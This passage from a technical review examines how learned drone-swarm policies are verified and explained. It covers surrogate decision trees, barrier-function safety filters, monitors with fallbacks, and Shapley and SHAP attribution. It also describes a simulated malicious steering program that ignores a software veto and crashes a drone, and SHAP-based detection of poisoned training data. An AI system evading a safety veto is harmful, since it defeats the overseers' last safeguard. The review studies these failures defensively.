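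The simulated episodes are better evidence than the formula. Under the networks, collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, with a 95% margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The researchers write that the differences between trees and networks on the safety requirements are within these margins, but in their table each of the three safety differences is larger than its margin. The differences are still small, and the trees did worse than the networks in all six comparisons, so here checking the trees underestimated the networks' performance.

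However, those episodes already test the network without a tree, and its collision rate in them was well below 1%. The tree would be most useful in conditions where nobody has simulated the network, but its fidelity there is unknown. Farooq and Iqbal say their software can recheck the trees for other starting positions, such as drones bunched together, without refitting them. But they measured fidelity from random starts, and most disagreements occurred in crowds, so fidelity would probably be lower from a bunched start. The developer would have to run the network from those positions to find out.

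Estimating how the other drones behave adds further error, which the researchers put at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a seven-drone swarm. That exceeds the 1% limit even before adding the estimated collision probability of 0.41%, although the researchers say the total stays well below the limit. For five drones, the same calculation gives 1.1%. The 0.08 figure may be too high, because it seems to come from a change in the total for all pairs. It is also not a true upper limit, because it only measures the change when the researchers halved the data used for the estimates.

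### Where the 1% limit comes from and what it allows

Farooq and Iqbal attribute their limit to an FAA circular, which they say specifies a probability below 1% for loss of separation in drone operations. They cite the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), which warns pilots about midair collisions and calls for better education and scanning. The 2022 edition is not mandatory and contains no such probability. Its only paragraph on unmanned aircraft tells pilots to watch out for them.

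The 1% limit is therefore best treated as the researchers' own choice. This swarm would fail a 1% limit on loss of separation if one applied, because the drones came too close in 2.8% of episodes according to the trees and 2.2% according to the simulation.

A probability per episode is also hard to compare with aviation targets, which are usually rates per flight hour. The study does not say how long a step lasts. If it lasts one second, a full episode takes 200 seconds and an hour contains 18 of them. The probability of at least one collision in an hour is then

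$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{18} \approx 5\%$$

With two steps per second it would be about 10%. At one step per second, the five drones would have a collision about every 92 drone hours. If each collision brought down both drones, the loss rate would be about twice what EASA allows at SORA's level II. A real swarm would have different speeds and spacing, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that 0.3% per episode is not a low risk by aviation standards.

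### What a tree with 1,800 tests explains

An engineer can trace any decision through one of these trees in at most 15 tests. The resulting explanation might be "move left, because the nearest target is more than six cells away, two drones are in radio range and the boundary is close". This is much more specific than an attention weight, and an investigator could use it to form a first idea of why a drone turned.

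Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that a computer can always list the rules that led one of VIPER's trees to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, so they cannot use it to predict what the policy will do. Five drones whose trees have 1,800 tests each have 9,000 tests between them, and a deadlock or collision depends on how two or more trees interact.

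Developers can prune a decision tree to make it smaller, but this changes its behaviour. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, removed branches step by step and measured the reward after each change. In a simulated moon landing, a tree with 1,024 end points earned about 90% of the original network's reward, while one with 121 earned 52% and one with 32 earned 78%. The smallest of these trees might be a reasonable controller, but its reward does not show that it makes the same decisions as the network. Ringer and Tokic judged readability only by the number of end points and did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

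A tree can also predict a drone's action correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The most common test in the drones' trees concerns the distance to the nearest target, which the model calculates from the target's true position. But a drone can detect targets only within two cells, so it may not have that information. The network may instead be reacting to a message or to its memory of earlier steps, which happen to correlate with that distance. A tree also cannot include anything that its designers left out of the 50 features, even if the network relies on it.

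For safety reviews, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by following the paths that lead to collision-prone end points. A person can read a subtree of that size and compare it with the requirement to keep drones apart. If the subtree shows that a drone keeps moving towards a target when a neighbour approaches from one side, testers can try that situation on the network.

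Such a subtree is about the size of a single path through a 15-level tree, so it may cover only one of many ways a collision could happen. The researchers do not report how many subtrees a reviewer would have to read or how closely each one matches the network. A path in one drone's tree also leaves out what the other drone does.

### Counterexamples as explanations

A checking program can also provide a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that breaks a requirement. The Pong counterexample begins with the ball near the edge of the screen. It explains the failure by showing how it happens, and it led Bastani and colleagues directly to two repairs.

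*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies this idea to teams of people and drones that search for casualties after a disaster. The largest model has 11 agents, including drones, a planning program and commanders who can change routes or take manual control. The researchers wrote the decision rules by hand and used a program called MCMAS to check requirements such as "do not enter a no-fly zone" and "do not stay above 500 feet". When a requirement fails, MCMAS produces a trace of the states and actions that led to the failure. An engineer can follow this trace back to the mistake in the model.

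The engineer can also step through the model from a chosen starting state and see which actions it allows. In one example, a drone loses contact and must either damage itself or hit people. The engineer scores how harmful each outcome is. The drone may take only the least harmful action under one rule, and no harmful action under another. The trace and the scores show why the model allows one action and not the other.

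These explanations match the model's decisions because the rules are written in the model. With a learned policy, a trace from a surrogate tree explains only the tree, but testers can check it by putting the real network in the same starting state and running the simulator. If the drones collide again, the testers have found a real fault and have a record of how it develops. If they don't, the fault may belong only to the tree, as in Pong. Surrogate trees are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, because a few runs may be enough to confirm a fault, but the network may still have faults that don't appear in the tree.

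Counterexamples are harder to read when a requirement limits the probability of a failure. One collision does not break a requirement that allows collisions in 1% of episodes, so a counterexample has to be a set of collision traces whose probabilities add up to more than 1%. An engineer might have to look through thousands of traces to find a common cause.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge and the remedies they propose

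Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their results are guaranteed upper limits. They tested only one radio range and only random starting positions. Continuous flight would require dividing positions and speeds into small steps, which they expect to multiply the number of states by 10 to 100. They say that swarms of more than seven or eight drones need a different way of combining the results. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a probability of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%. This exceeds the 1% limit, although the researchers describe it as approaching the limit.

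For larger swarms, they suggest checking clusters of nearby drones together and then combining the clusters. They also propose replacing each estimated probability in the model with a range, so PRISM can calculate the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8% and to take two to three times as long. Finally, they suggest giving each drone a contract, such as sending an "avoid" message at least 90% of the time when another drone is within three cells. The checker could then use the contract instead of a rough statistical model of that drone.

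These remedies mainly address the uncertainty about the other drones. They do not close the gap between tree and network, because someone would still have to show that the network stays within the ranges and meets the contracts. Tools such as COOL-MC avoid the gap by building the probabilistic model directly from the network's decisions, but Farooq and Iqbal note that these tools handle only single agents. For deployment, they recommend combining the checks before flight with a monitor that watches the swarm in flight.

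## Limiting what the policy may do in flight

In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler monitor checks what a learned policy is about to do and overrides it when necessary. Engineers then don't have to predict every command the policy will issue, as long as they can limit what the drone does in response.

### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

In the basic arrangement, the learned policy normally controls the drone while a monitor compares the drone's state with a safety limit. If the drone gets too close to the limit, a switch hands control to a simple fallback controller, such as "brake and hover", that engineers can analyse by conventional means. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller protects a complex one, and names ASTM F3269 as the standard that brought it into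 drone practice.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a forestry drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 10 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 4 m/s². It covers 2 metres before it starts braking and another 12.5 metres before it stops. If its position estimate may be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor must switch at least 17.5 metres from the edge. The rule also needs a second threshold for handing control back, or the drone may switch repeatedly between its two controllers. In one of Borghoff and colleagues' simulations, drones stop for an obstacle closer than 10 metres and resume only when it is more than 12 metres away.

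This calculation does not depend on how the policy works. An authority could therefore certify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, along with the sensors they rely on, and let the policy stay opaque. Engineers write the code for these parts by hand, so they can trace each line to a requirement. Developers could also retrain the policy without redoing the safety proof, whereas retraining may invalidate flight-test evidence. The argument holds only if the drone has a safe action in every state that the monitor allows, which in a swarm depends on what the other drones are doing.

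A shield applies the same principle to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. Engineers write a logical rule, such as "two drones are never in the same cell", and the shield blocks any action that could break it. Shields work on a simplified model of the world, divided into separate states, as Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*. For vehicles that move continuously, a common alternative is a filter based on a barrier function.

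### A barrier for two drones

Let *r* be the distance between two drones and *d* the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is

$$h = r^2 - d^2$$

It is positive when the drones are far enough apart and zero at the limit. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

*a* sets how quickly the drones may use up their margin. As long as they meet this condition, *h* stays at or above its starting value times *e*^(−*at*), which never reaches zero. Drones that start more than *d* apart therefore stay more than *d* apart.

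The condition amounts to a speed limit. The rate of change of *h* is 2*r* times the rate of change of *r*, so if *v* is the speed at which the drones close in on each other,

$$v \le \frac{a\,(r^2 - d^2)}{2r}$$

With a minimum separation of 2 metres and *a* = 1 per second, drones 5 metres apart may approach each other at up to 2.1 metres per second. The limit falls to about 0.83 metres per second at 3 metres and to zero at 2 metres.

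Suppose the drones are 5 metres apart and their policies ask them to fly straight at each other at 1.5 metres per second each. The closing speed would be 3 metres per second, which is too fast. The filter finds the velocities *u* closest to the requested ones that meet the condition:

$$\min_{u_1,u_2}\; \|u_1 - u_1^{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \|u_2 - u_2^{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

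The answer is 1.05 metres per second each. The filter would have left any requested sideways motion alone, because sideways motion does not change the distance at that instant. Requests that already meet the condition pass through unchanged. Quadratic programs like this one are quick to solve. Wu and colleagues' filter, which solves one for each robot, took at most 6.1 milliseconds per step.

### From two drones to a thousand

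Every pair of neighbours adds a condition, and each drone's best action depends on what the others do. A central filter that solves for all the drones together therefore soon becomes too slow as the swarm grows. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, could not run such a filter for more than 32 simulated drones. Their alternative is a neural barrier function computed only from one drone's surroundings.

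GCBF+ represents the swarm as a graph whose nodes are the drones and the points where their laser rays hit obstacles. Each drone is linked to the nodes within its sensing range. One neural network turns a drone's surroundings into a value of *h*, and a second turns them into an action. A neighbour's influence on *h* fades to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so *h* does not jump when a drone enters or leaves. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a function meets the barrier condition in every arrangement, and is positive only where the drones are safe, it keeps a swarm of any size safe.

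Training the networks on scenes with eight drones took about three hours on a desktop computer. The training program simulates the current policy and labels an arrangement safe if no collision follows within a set number of steps, usually 32, and unsafe if the drones are already colliding. It then penalises the first network for giving *h* the wrong sign or breaking the barrier condition. The second network learns to imitate the central filter, which is practical to run during training.

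In flight, the second network controls the drone, and no separate filter checks its actions. GCBF+ therefore trains a safer policy rather than placing a certified monitor around an untrusted one, so the argument that opacity is harmless does not apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated up to 1,024 drones. With simplified flight dynamics and plenty of space, more than 98% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, even among 128 obstacles. Crowding reduces safety, as Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025) found in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* when they put more and more simulated quadrotors into the same volume:

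| Drones in the same volume | Drones that never collided, using GCBF+ |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 64 | 96.5% |
| 128 | 93.6% |
| 256 | 88.8% |
| 512 | 77.8% |

With 512 drones, about 114 collided per run on average. Bousias and colleagues' own version raises the figure for 64 drones to 98.8%. Its networks treat a scene and any rotation of it about the vertical axis as equivalent, so they don't have to learn each orientation separately.

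The hardware tests were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues had up to eight palm-sized Crazyflie drones swap places across a circle. Six drones did this 32 times without a collision, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate per trial is about 9%. Eight trials with large obstacles also succeeded, and in another test the drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random. A laptop calculated all the actions, an external system measured the drones' positions, and software simulated the laser readings. These flights therefore provide little evidence about drones that have to rely on their own sensors and computers.

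### Barriers that are proved and barriers that are learned

The any-size theorem guarantees safety only if the network is a barrier function. Training checks the barrier condition only on sampled arrangements, so it does not prove that the network is one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to verify formally that their networks always keep the drones safe.

In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), a learned barrier for a single quadrotor met its condition in at least 99% of the states checked, but with only that barrier and its filter, the drone still collided in 5 of 576 simulated flights, by at most 6.6 centimetres. Adding a backup check prevented all the collisions, but nobody has certified that check either.

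Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) try to prove the condition in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. A verification program searches for any state where the barrier fails. If it finds one, they add that state and similar ones to the training data, retrain and search again until the program finds none. The proof concerns a learned model of how the vehicles move, so it allows for the model's error. The researchers measure that error at points on a grid, and the proof holds for the real vehicles only if the error is no larger between those points.

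They tested the method in simulation with four ground robots and a platoon of four road vehicles. Their theorem, as written, does not support their claim that a certificate for a small team can carry over to a larger one without a new proof. It requires each vehicle in the new team to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified team, which has too few vehicles if the new team is larger. Verified neural barriers therefore still cover far smaller groups than the unverified ones.

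*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) defines the barrier for very large swarms in terms of the swarm's density and derives rules for individual vehicles from it. These rules converge to the group-level ones as the number of vehicles grows without limit. A cap on density would not by itself stop two drones from colliding. The method has been tested only in simulation.

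### Guarded Swarms and a safeguard outside the software

A filter that runs on the same computer as the policy can fail with it or be compromised by the same attacker. *Guarded Swarms* (2026) proposes to put the last safeguard in analogue circuits, which compare electrical signals directly and run no software. Separate circuits would limit thrust and tilt, detect nearby objects and provide an emergency stop, and any one of them could block a command within microseconds. According to *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), the circuits would sit between the flight controller and the motors.

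Borghoff and colleagues tested the design of this analogue safety board in simulation in November 2026, when the board itself had not been built. They simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The vehicles ran real autopilot code, but the board was a program on the same computer as everything else.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the program that steers one drone with a malicious version that flew it at a building. At first, the board's veto worked only if the steering program obeyed it. The malicious version ignored the veto, and the drone hit the building at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs. The researchers then added an independent gate that passed on only the commands the board had approved, and the drone stopped about 6 metres short of the building in all ten runs. The board and its limits were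 the same both times, so the difference came from where the veto was enforced.

The simulation also exposed weaknesses in the board. It rejects sensor readings that are too old, so it needs a clock. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board blocked every command and grounded a healthy vehicle. When they froze it at a plausible time and stopped the sensors, the board kept accepting the last readings. The proposed analogue circuits would not need a clock, but researchers would have to test a physical board to find out whether the circuits are as fast and independent as intended.

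### When no safe action exists

The two-drone filter above treats velocity as something a drone can change instantly. At 20 metres it would let the drones close at 9.9 metres per second. If they can reduce their closing speed by only 1 metre per second each second, they need 49 metres to stop and have 18. Wu and colleagues use a barrier that accounts for braking and caps the closing speed at

$$v \le \sqrt{2A\,(r-d)}$$

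where *A* is the pair's combined braking. The cap at 20 metres is then 6 metres per second, from which the drones can just stop in time.

The filter works only if its braking figure is right. Wu and colleagues gave a simulated heavy drone the braking figure for a stronger model and flew it towards a person walking straight at it. When the filter was set to brake late, the drone came too close in 48% of encounters with the wrong figure and in none with the correct one. A quadrotor also has to tilt before it can slow down. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter which only adjusts position commands can conflict with this tilting. Their filter controls the turning forces directly, and it avoided obstacles in real flights with a single drone.

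Even with accurate braking figures, it can be impossible to meet every pair's safety condition at once. For example, three drones might be flying in a row, 2.3 metres apart, with a minimum separation of 2 metres. Each can accelerate or brake at 0.5 m/s². The middle drone hovers while the outer two fly towards it at 0.7 m/s. The closing speed limit for each neighbouring pair is 0.77 m/s, so every pair passes the check. But that limit is calculated for two drones that both accelerate away from each other, and the middle drone can't back away from one neighbour without approaching the other. An outer drone braking alone needs 0.49 metres to stop but has only 0.3 metres before it breaches the minimum, and there is too little time to swerve.

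Wu and colleagues prove that such states exist for any three vehicles of this kind. Making the filter more cautious by a fixed amount does not remove the problem, because a long enough chain of vehicles recreates it.

They also measured how often it happens in a simulated warehouse where eight robots, including two drones, worked among four people who ignored them. Depending on the scenario, 20% to 70% of 40-second episodes included a breach of a required distance, with the highest rate in a version with 32 robots. Every breach followed a moment when a robot could meet each of its conditions separately but not all of them together. Most breaches were shallow, with the deepest intrusion typically 10% to 17% of the required distance.

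These results weaken the case for ignoring the policy. In the basic scenario, with the same filter, a simple hand-written controller had breaches in 22% of episodes, while a policy trained with the filter had them in 12%. The policy affects how often the swarm gets into situations that the filter can't resolve. If the filter cannot guarantee a safe action, an authority also needs evidence about the policy.

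### Wrong positions and neighbours without the filter

The filter calculates distances from estimated positions. If each drone's estimate may be wrong by half a metre, two drones that must stay 2 metres apart need an estimated separation of at least 3 metres. This margin can cover ordinary errors, but the false GPS signals that Yao and colleagues studied shifted positions by 5 or 10 metres. Allowing for errors that large would make close formations impossible.

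Sensors can also miss a neighbour completely. In an early version of Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, a software fault sent both drones after the same target, and they collided while their safety boards were working. Each drone had a single laser beam pointing forwards, which missed the other drone because they approached each other from above, below and the side. After the impact, the board detected the excessive tilt but responded by holding position, which can't right an overturned drone.

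Many filters also assume that neighbouring drones will help avoid a collision. In the 5-metre example, each drone slows to 1.05 metres per second. If one of them has no filter and keeps flying at 1.5, the closing speed is 2.55 metres per second, above the cap of 2.1. A filter that assumes the neighbour will not slow down must limit its own drone to 0.6 metres per second. By the time the two are 3 metres apart, that drone has to back away at 0.67 metres per second, which may bring it too close to a drone behind it.

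Zhang and colleagues say that GCBF+ meets its barrier condition in flight if all the other drones follow the same policy. A crewed helicopter, a bird or a drone from another fire service would not follow it. Wu and colleagues' filter makes the robot responsible for the whole manoeuvre when it meets a person, but this requires a limit on how fast the person can accelerate.

### Deadlock and fallbacks that clash

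Two drones that fly straight at each other under the simple filter slow almost to a stop just over 2 metres apart. The filter prevents a collision, but neither drone goes around the other because neither policy commanded sideways motion. Zhang and colleagues believe such deadlocks are one reason fewer of their drones reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Drones whose policy was trained with a reward for arriving kept reaching their goals, but they collided more often.

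Braking whenever the filter has no solution makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-written filter that braked in this way. Nearly all its drones avoided collisions, but many never reached their destinations. They suspect the remaining collisions happened because the simulated filter acted in discrete time steps, while its proof assumes continuous control.

A fallback can also be safe for one drone but dangerous when several use it together. Suppose two drones fly one behind the other at 10 metres per second, 5 metres apart, and both receive the order to brake and hover. The leader brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in 12.5 metres. The follower carries a heavier load, so it brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 16.7 metres. They end up 0.8 metres apart, closer than the 2-metre minimum, although each has carried out its fallback correctly. "Return to the launch point" can be dangerous too if a jammed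 radio link triggers it on every drone, because they all head for the same spot.

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a hardware design in which safeguards close to the motors provide each vehicle's fail-safe behaviour. The researchers have not yet solved how to adapt the coordination between vehicles when some fail or leave while keeping the hardware's guarantees, which they describe as an open problem, and they have not built a complete prototype. A developer who relies on fallbacks would have to test them with every drone switching to them at once and with only some switching.

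### What the filter leaves unassured

A barrier protects only against the hazards that someone has written into it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a filter that looked up required distances in a hand-written table. Robots with hazardous loads had to stay 2 metres from people, but the table did not list chemicals as a type of load. When robots carried chemicals, the filter used its default of 0.8 metres, and 99% of episodes included a breach. Their own method can work out the right distance, but only after someone has declared that chemicals are hazardous.

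Even with a perfect barrier for the distances between them, the fire service's search drones might blow loose rock onto the hiker with their rotors. The monitor would not intervene, because every condition would still hold.

The filter can enforce separation rules, but it does not ensure that the swarm completes its mission. Six drones could follow every separation rule while hovering over the launch site until their batteries run low, but they would not find anyone. The developer has to examine the policy's behaviour to show that the swarm searches the whole hillside or that it rarely needs the filter. The filter's records can help by showing what the policy requested, which limit applied and how much the filter changed the action, but they do not show why the policy made the request.

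## Tracing decisions to inputs and to individual drones

Attribution methods try to explain a trained policy's behavior by assigning credit. Some divide credit for a drone's decision among the policy's inputs, such as a distance reading or a message, and others divide credit for the team's result among the drones. Both kinds give each input or drone a number, and people can easily mistake what that number measures.

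### Saliency, SHAP and attention weights

A saliency map marks the inputs to which a policy's output is most sensitive. One method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes in response to a very small change in each input. Another method is to blur or cover part of a camera image and record how much the policy's preferences among actions shift. Gradients can miss the cause of a decision. If a drone brakes with probability 0.99 when it is 1 metre from its neighbour, and would do the same at 1.1 metres, the gradient for distance is almost zero, even though the drone is braking because of the distance.

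SHAP measures the effect of larger changes. It starts with none of the inputs known, reveals them one at a time in every possible order, and assigns each input the average change it causes in the policy's output. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.1 when it has neither a range reading nor a neighbour's message, 0.5 with the reading alone, 0.3 with the message alone and 0.9 with both. The reading adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The message's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

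A network can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, describe three common choices:

- **A fixed reference value.** A distance of zero, for example, would mimic a neighbour touching the drone.
- **Values drawn from recorded data without regard to the other inputs.** This can create impossible situations, such as a neighbour 20 metres away, closing at 2 metres per second, that will collide in half a second.
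- **Values that fit the other inputs.** These are realistic but hard to estimate, and an input that the network ignores may get credit because it is correlated with one that the network uses.

The last two agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of a drone's inputs. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which analysts should report with the result.

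Attention weights differ from both because the network calculates them itself while it runs. In the policy that Zhou and colleagues trained, the weight that drone *i* gives to neighbour *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij}\cdot k_{ij}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_{ir}\cdot k_{ir}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, l_{ij}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *l* are lists of numbers that the network computes for each neighbour, and *d* is the length of *q* and *k*. The policy acts on the blend *c*ᵢ and the drone's own observations, which include the neighbours' states, so a neighbour can influence the action without going through the weights. What a neighbour adds to the blend also depends on both its weight and *l*, so ranking neighbours by weight can put their contributions in the wrong order. For example, if *l* has a single entry, a neighbour with a weight of 0.5 and an *l* of 0.1 adds 0.05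 to the blend, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an *l* of 2 adds 0.2.

The analyst also has to decide what to explain. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour from the outcomes of that behaviour and from predictions of those outcomes. If a message determines whether a drone passes a tree on the left or the right, and both sides are equally safe, the message strongly influences the drone's behaviour but does not affect the outcome. Attributing a critic's estimate of future reward to its inputs would explain a prediction. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused these targets and did not explain outcomes. An accident investigator usually needs explanations of both the behaviour and the outcome.

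### What draws a drone's attention

Zhou and colleagues studied why their drones give more weight to some neighbours than to others. They described each neighbour with readable variables, such as its distance, rank by nearness, turn rate and risk of collision. They then fitted a surrogate model with XGBoost, a tree-based method, to predict the attention weights from these variables, and applied SHAP to the surrogate.

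A neighbour's distance and its rank by nearness mattered most. In sparse groups, attention favoured the three nearest neighbours, and near the intended spacing it was spread almost evenly over all six. Attention rose for neighbours that were turning towards the drone or would soon collide with it. It also rose for neighbours at high risk of hitting an obstacle, even when the drone itself was safe.

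The surrogate's *R*² on held-out data was 0.618, so it accounted for about 62% of the variation in the attention weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore say that the SHAP values describe the surrogate and not the neural policy. The attention weights are also only one stage in choosing an action. An engineer who uses these SHAP values to explain a turn has to assume that the surrogate predicts the weights correctly and that the weights caused the turn.

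They also warn that the patterns are associations and do not establish causes. For example, the finding about obstacles might mean that the policy anticipates a neighbour's evasive manoeuvre, but a neighbour heading for an obstacle is often already braking or turning, and the network may respond only to that motion. Zhou and colleagues call for targeted interventions to settle such questions. A tester could put a simulated obstacle in a neighbour's path without changing the neighbour's motion, and check whether the weight rises. The tester could then fix all six weights at one sixth and check whether the drone flies differently.

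### Dividing the team's result among its drones

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's result among the members. SHAP applies it to inputs, but it can also divide a swarm's result among its drones. If *N* is the set of *n* drones and *v*(*S*) is the result that a smaller group *S* would achieve, drone *i* gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

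The bracketed term is what drone *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before drone *i*. The formula therefore averages the drone's contribution over all joining orders.

Suppose drones A and B each cover the same 4 units of ground and drone C covers another 2, so the team covers 6. The drones can join the team in six different orders. A adds 4 units in the three orders where it joins before B and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. B's value is also 2 by the same reasoning, and C's is 2 because it always adds 2 units. The three values add up to the team's 6 units.

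The picture changes if someone removes drones from the complete team:

| Drones lost | Units still covered | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley value divides credit for the 6 units fairly among the drones. Beechey and colleagues call a division fair if the shares add up to the total, drones with equal contributions get equal shares, a drone that never adds anything gets zero, and each drone's shares are added together when results are. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division meets these conditions. Developers can use these shares to reward each drone during training.

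A safety engineer usually needs to know what happens if a drone fails, which the removal figures show. An engineer who relied on the Shapley values would think the three drones equally critical and might assign the only spare to A, although C is the one without a backup. The removal figures for A and B are both zero, but the swarm loses 4 units if both drones fail. Drones that share a policy can fail together, so the engineer also has to look at combined losses.

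Exact Shapley values require the result for every possible group, which means 8 groups for three drones and more than a million for twenty. Researchers therefore use approximations, some of which measure a different quantity. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, presents the Shapley formula but credits each agent with the reward lost when that agent alone is removed. In the example, that method would give A and B no credit for covering two thirds of the ground.

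The result also depends on what "removed" means. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, has agents outside the group follow a baseline policy instead of disappearing. An "absent" drone that hovers can still block a corridor, relay messages and appear in its neighbours' observations, while one that flies home soon stops doing any of these. An analyst has to choose the baseline that matches the failure being investigated.

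### Drones that misbehave

A faulty drone may do more harm than a missing one. In the example, drone A is redundant, but if it flew into C, the team would lose C's 2 units. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of this kind of failure. It defines an agent's importance at each moment as the change in the team's reward if that agent acts at random. The method is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

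Trying every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so the researchers train a second set of policies to choose which agents to randomise. These policies are rewarded for randomising many agents and penalised if the team's reward changes. They learn not to randomise the important agents, so a low probability of being randomised indicates high importance. The method can query the agents' observations and actions, and does not need access to their networks.

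Redundancy can still distort its results. In the example, the second set of policies could randomise either A or B, but not both, with little loss of performance, provided that no collision followed. They might learn to randomise only B, which would make A look important and B unimportant even though the two do the same job.

To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues randomised the agent that each method named as most important and compared the damage with that from randomising an agent picked by chance:

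$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|R_{\text{named}} - R_{\text{original}}|}{|R_{\text{chance}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A score of 1 means that a method did no better than chance. Over 500 episodes in each of seven tasks, taken from StarCraft battles, simulated football and particle navigation, the proposed method scored 11% to 118% higher than three rival methods. The rivals, which included one based on gradients and one based on the value estimates used in training, scored close to 1 or below it in a battle with 27 agents.

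This test favoured the new method, because the researchers had trained it on the same kind of intervention. Two other tests are more independent. When the researchers added noise to the observations of the agents each method identified as important, the 27-agent team's reward fell by 1.41 points for the new method and by 0.35 to 0.48 for the others. When they replaced those agents' actions with ones from successful episodes, the reward rose by 1.11 points for the new method and by 0.84 to 0.90 for the others. They also showed replays to 36 people, 75% of whom found the new method's explanations closer to their intuition, which is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity.

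The researchers leave large drone swarms to future work. To apply the method to drones, a tester would need to replace the random actions with realistic faults, such as a drifting position estimate or a motor losing power.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how one agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and gets credit for making the other player's policy more certain of taking the newly opened path. The calculation uses only the policies' action probabilities and needs no reward, so it could help an investigator trace a fault from one drone to the next. But greater certainty doesn't show that a drone's choice is correct, since a false message could make it more certain of a course that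 leads into an obstacle.

### Explanation methods in simulated air combat

*Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for trained teams of agents and adapts several to simulated air combat scenarios. The researchers see the lack of explainability as an obstacle to using such agents in sensitive military settings. They aim to connect the tactics that agents learn with reasoning that people can follow, both for strategic planning and for training military personnel.

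*Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into the components its designers defined. The paper reports that this revealed strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics in different situations. A similar breakdown of Zhou and colleagues' energy terms might show that a drone's expected reward for staying with the group outweighed its expected penalty for a close pass. In their system, however, one network estimates the reward and another chooses the actions, so the breakdown would explain the estimate but not necessarily the choice.

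### Looking for poisoned training data

Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, used SHAP to look for signs of tampering with training data. In their simulated task, drones form groups to observe points of interest, and adding a drone to a group can do more harm than good. The groups form through an evolutionary game in which the drones start with random strategies and adjust them according to how well they work.

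The researchers solved the game for 10,000 random starting arrangements, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the best group from the drones' coordinates. It was right about 90% of the time. Next they added false coordinates and poor groupings to the training data, in amounts from 10% to 40%, and compared the SHAP values of the clean and poisoned models on 100 samples.

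At 40% poison, the model's accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%. The statistical comparison of SHAP values gave these results:

| Poisoned data | *p*-value against the clean model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 0.0007 |

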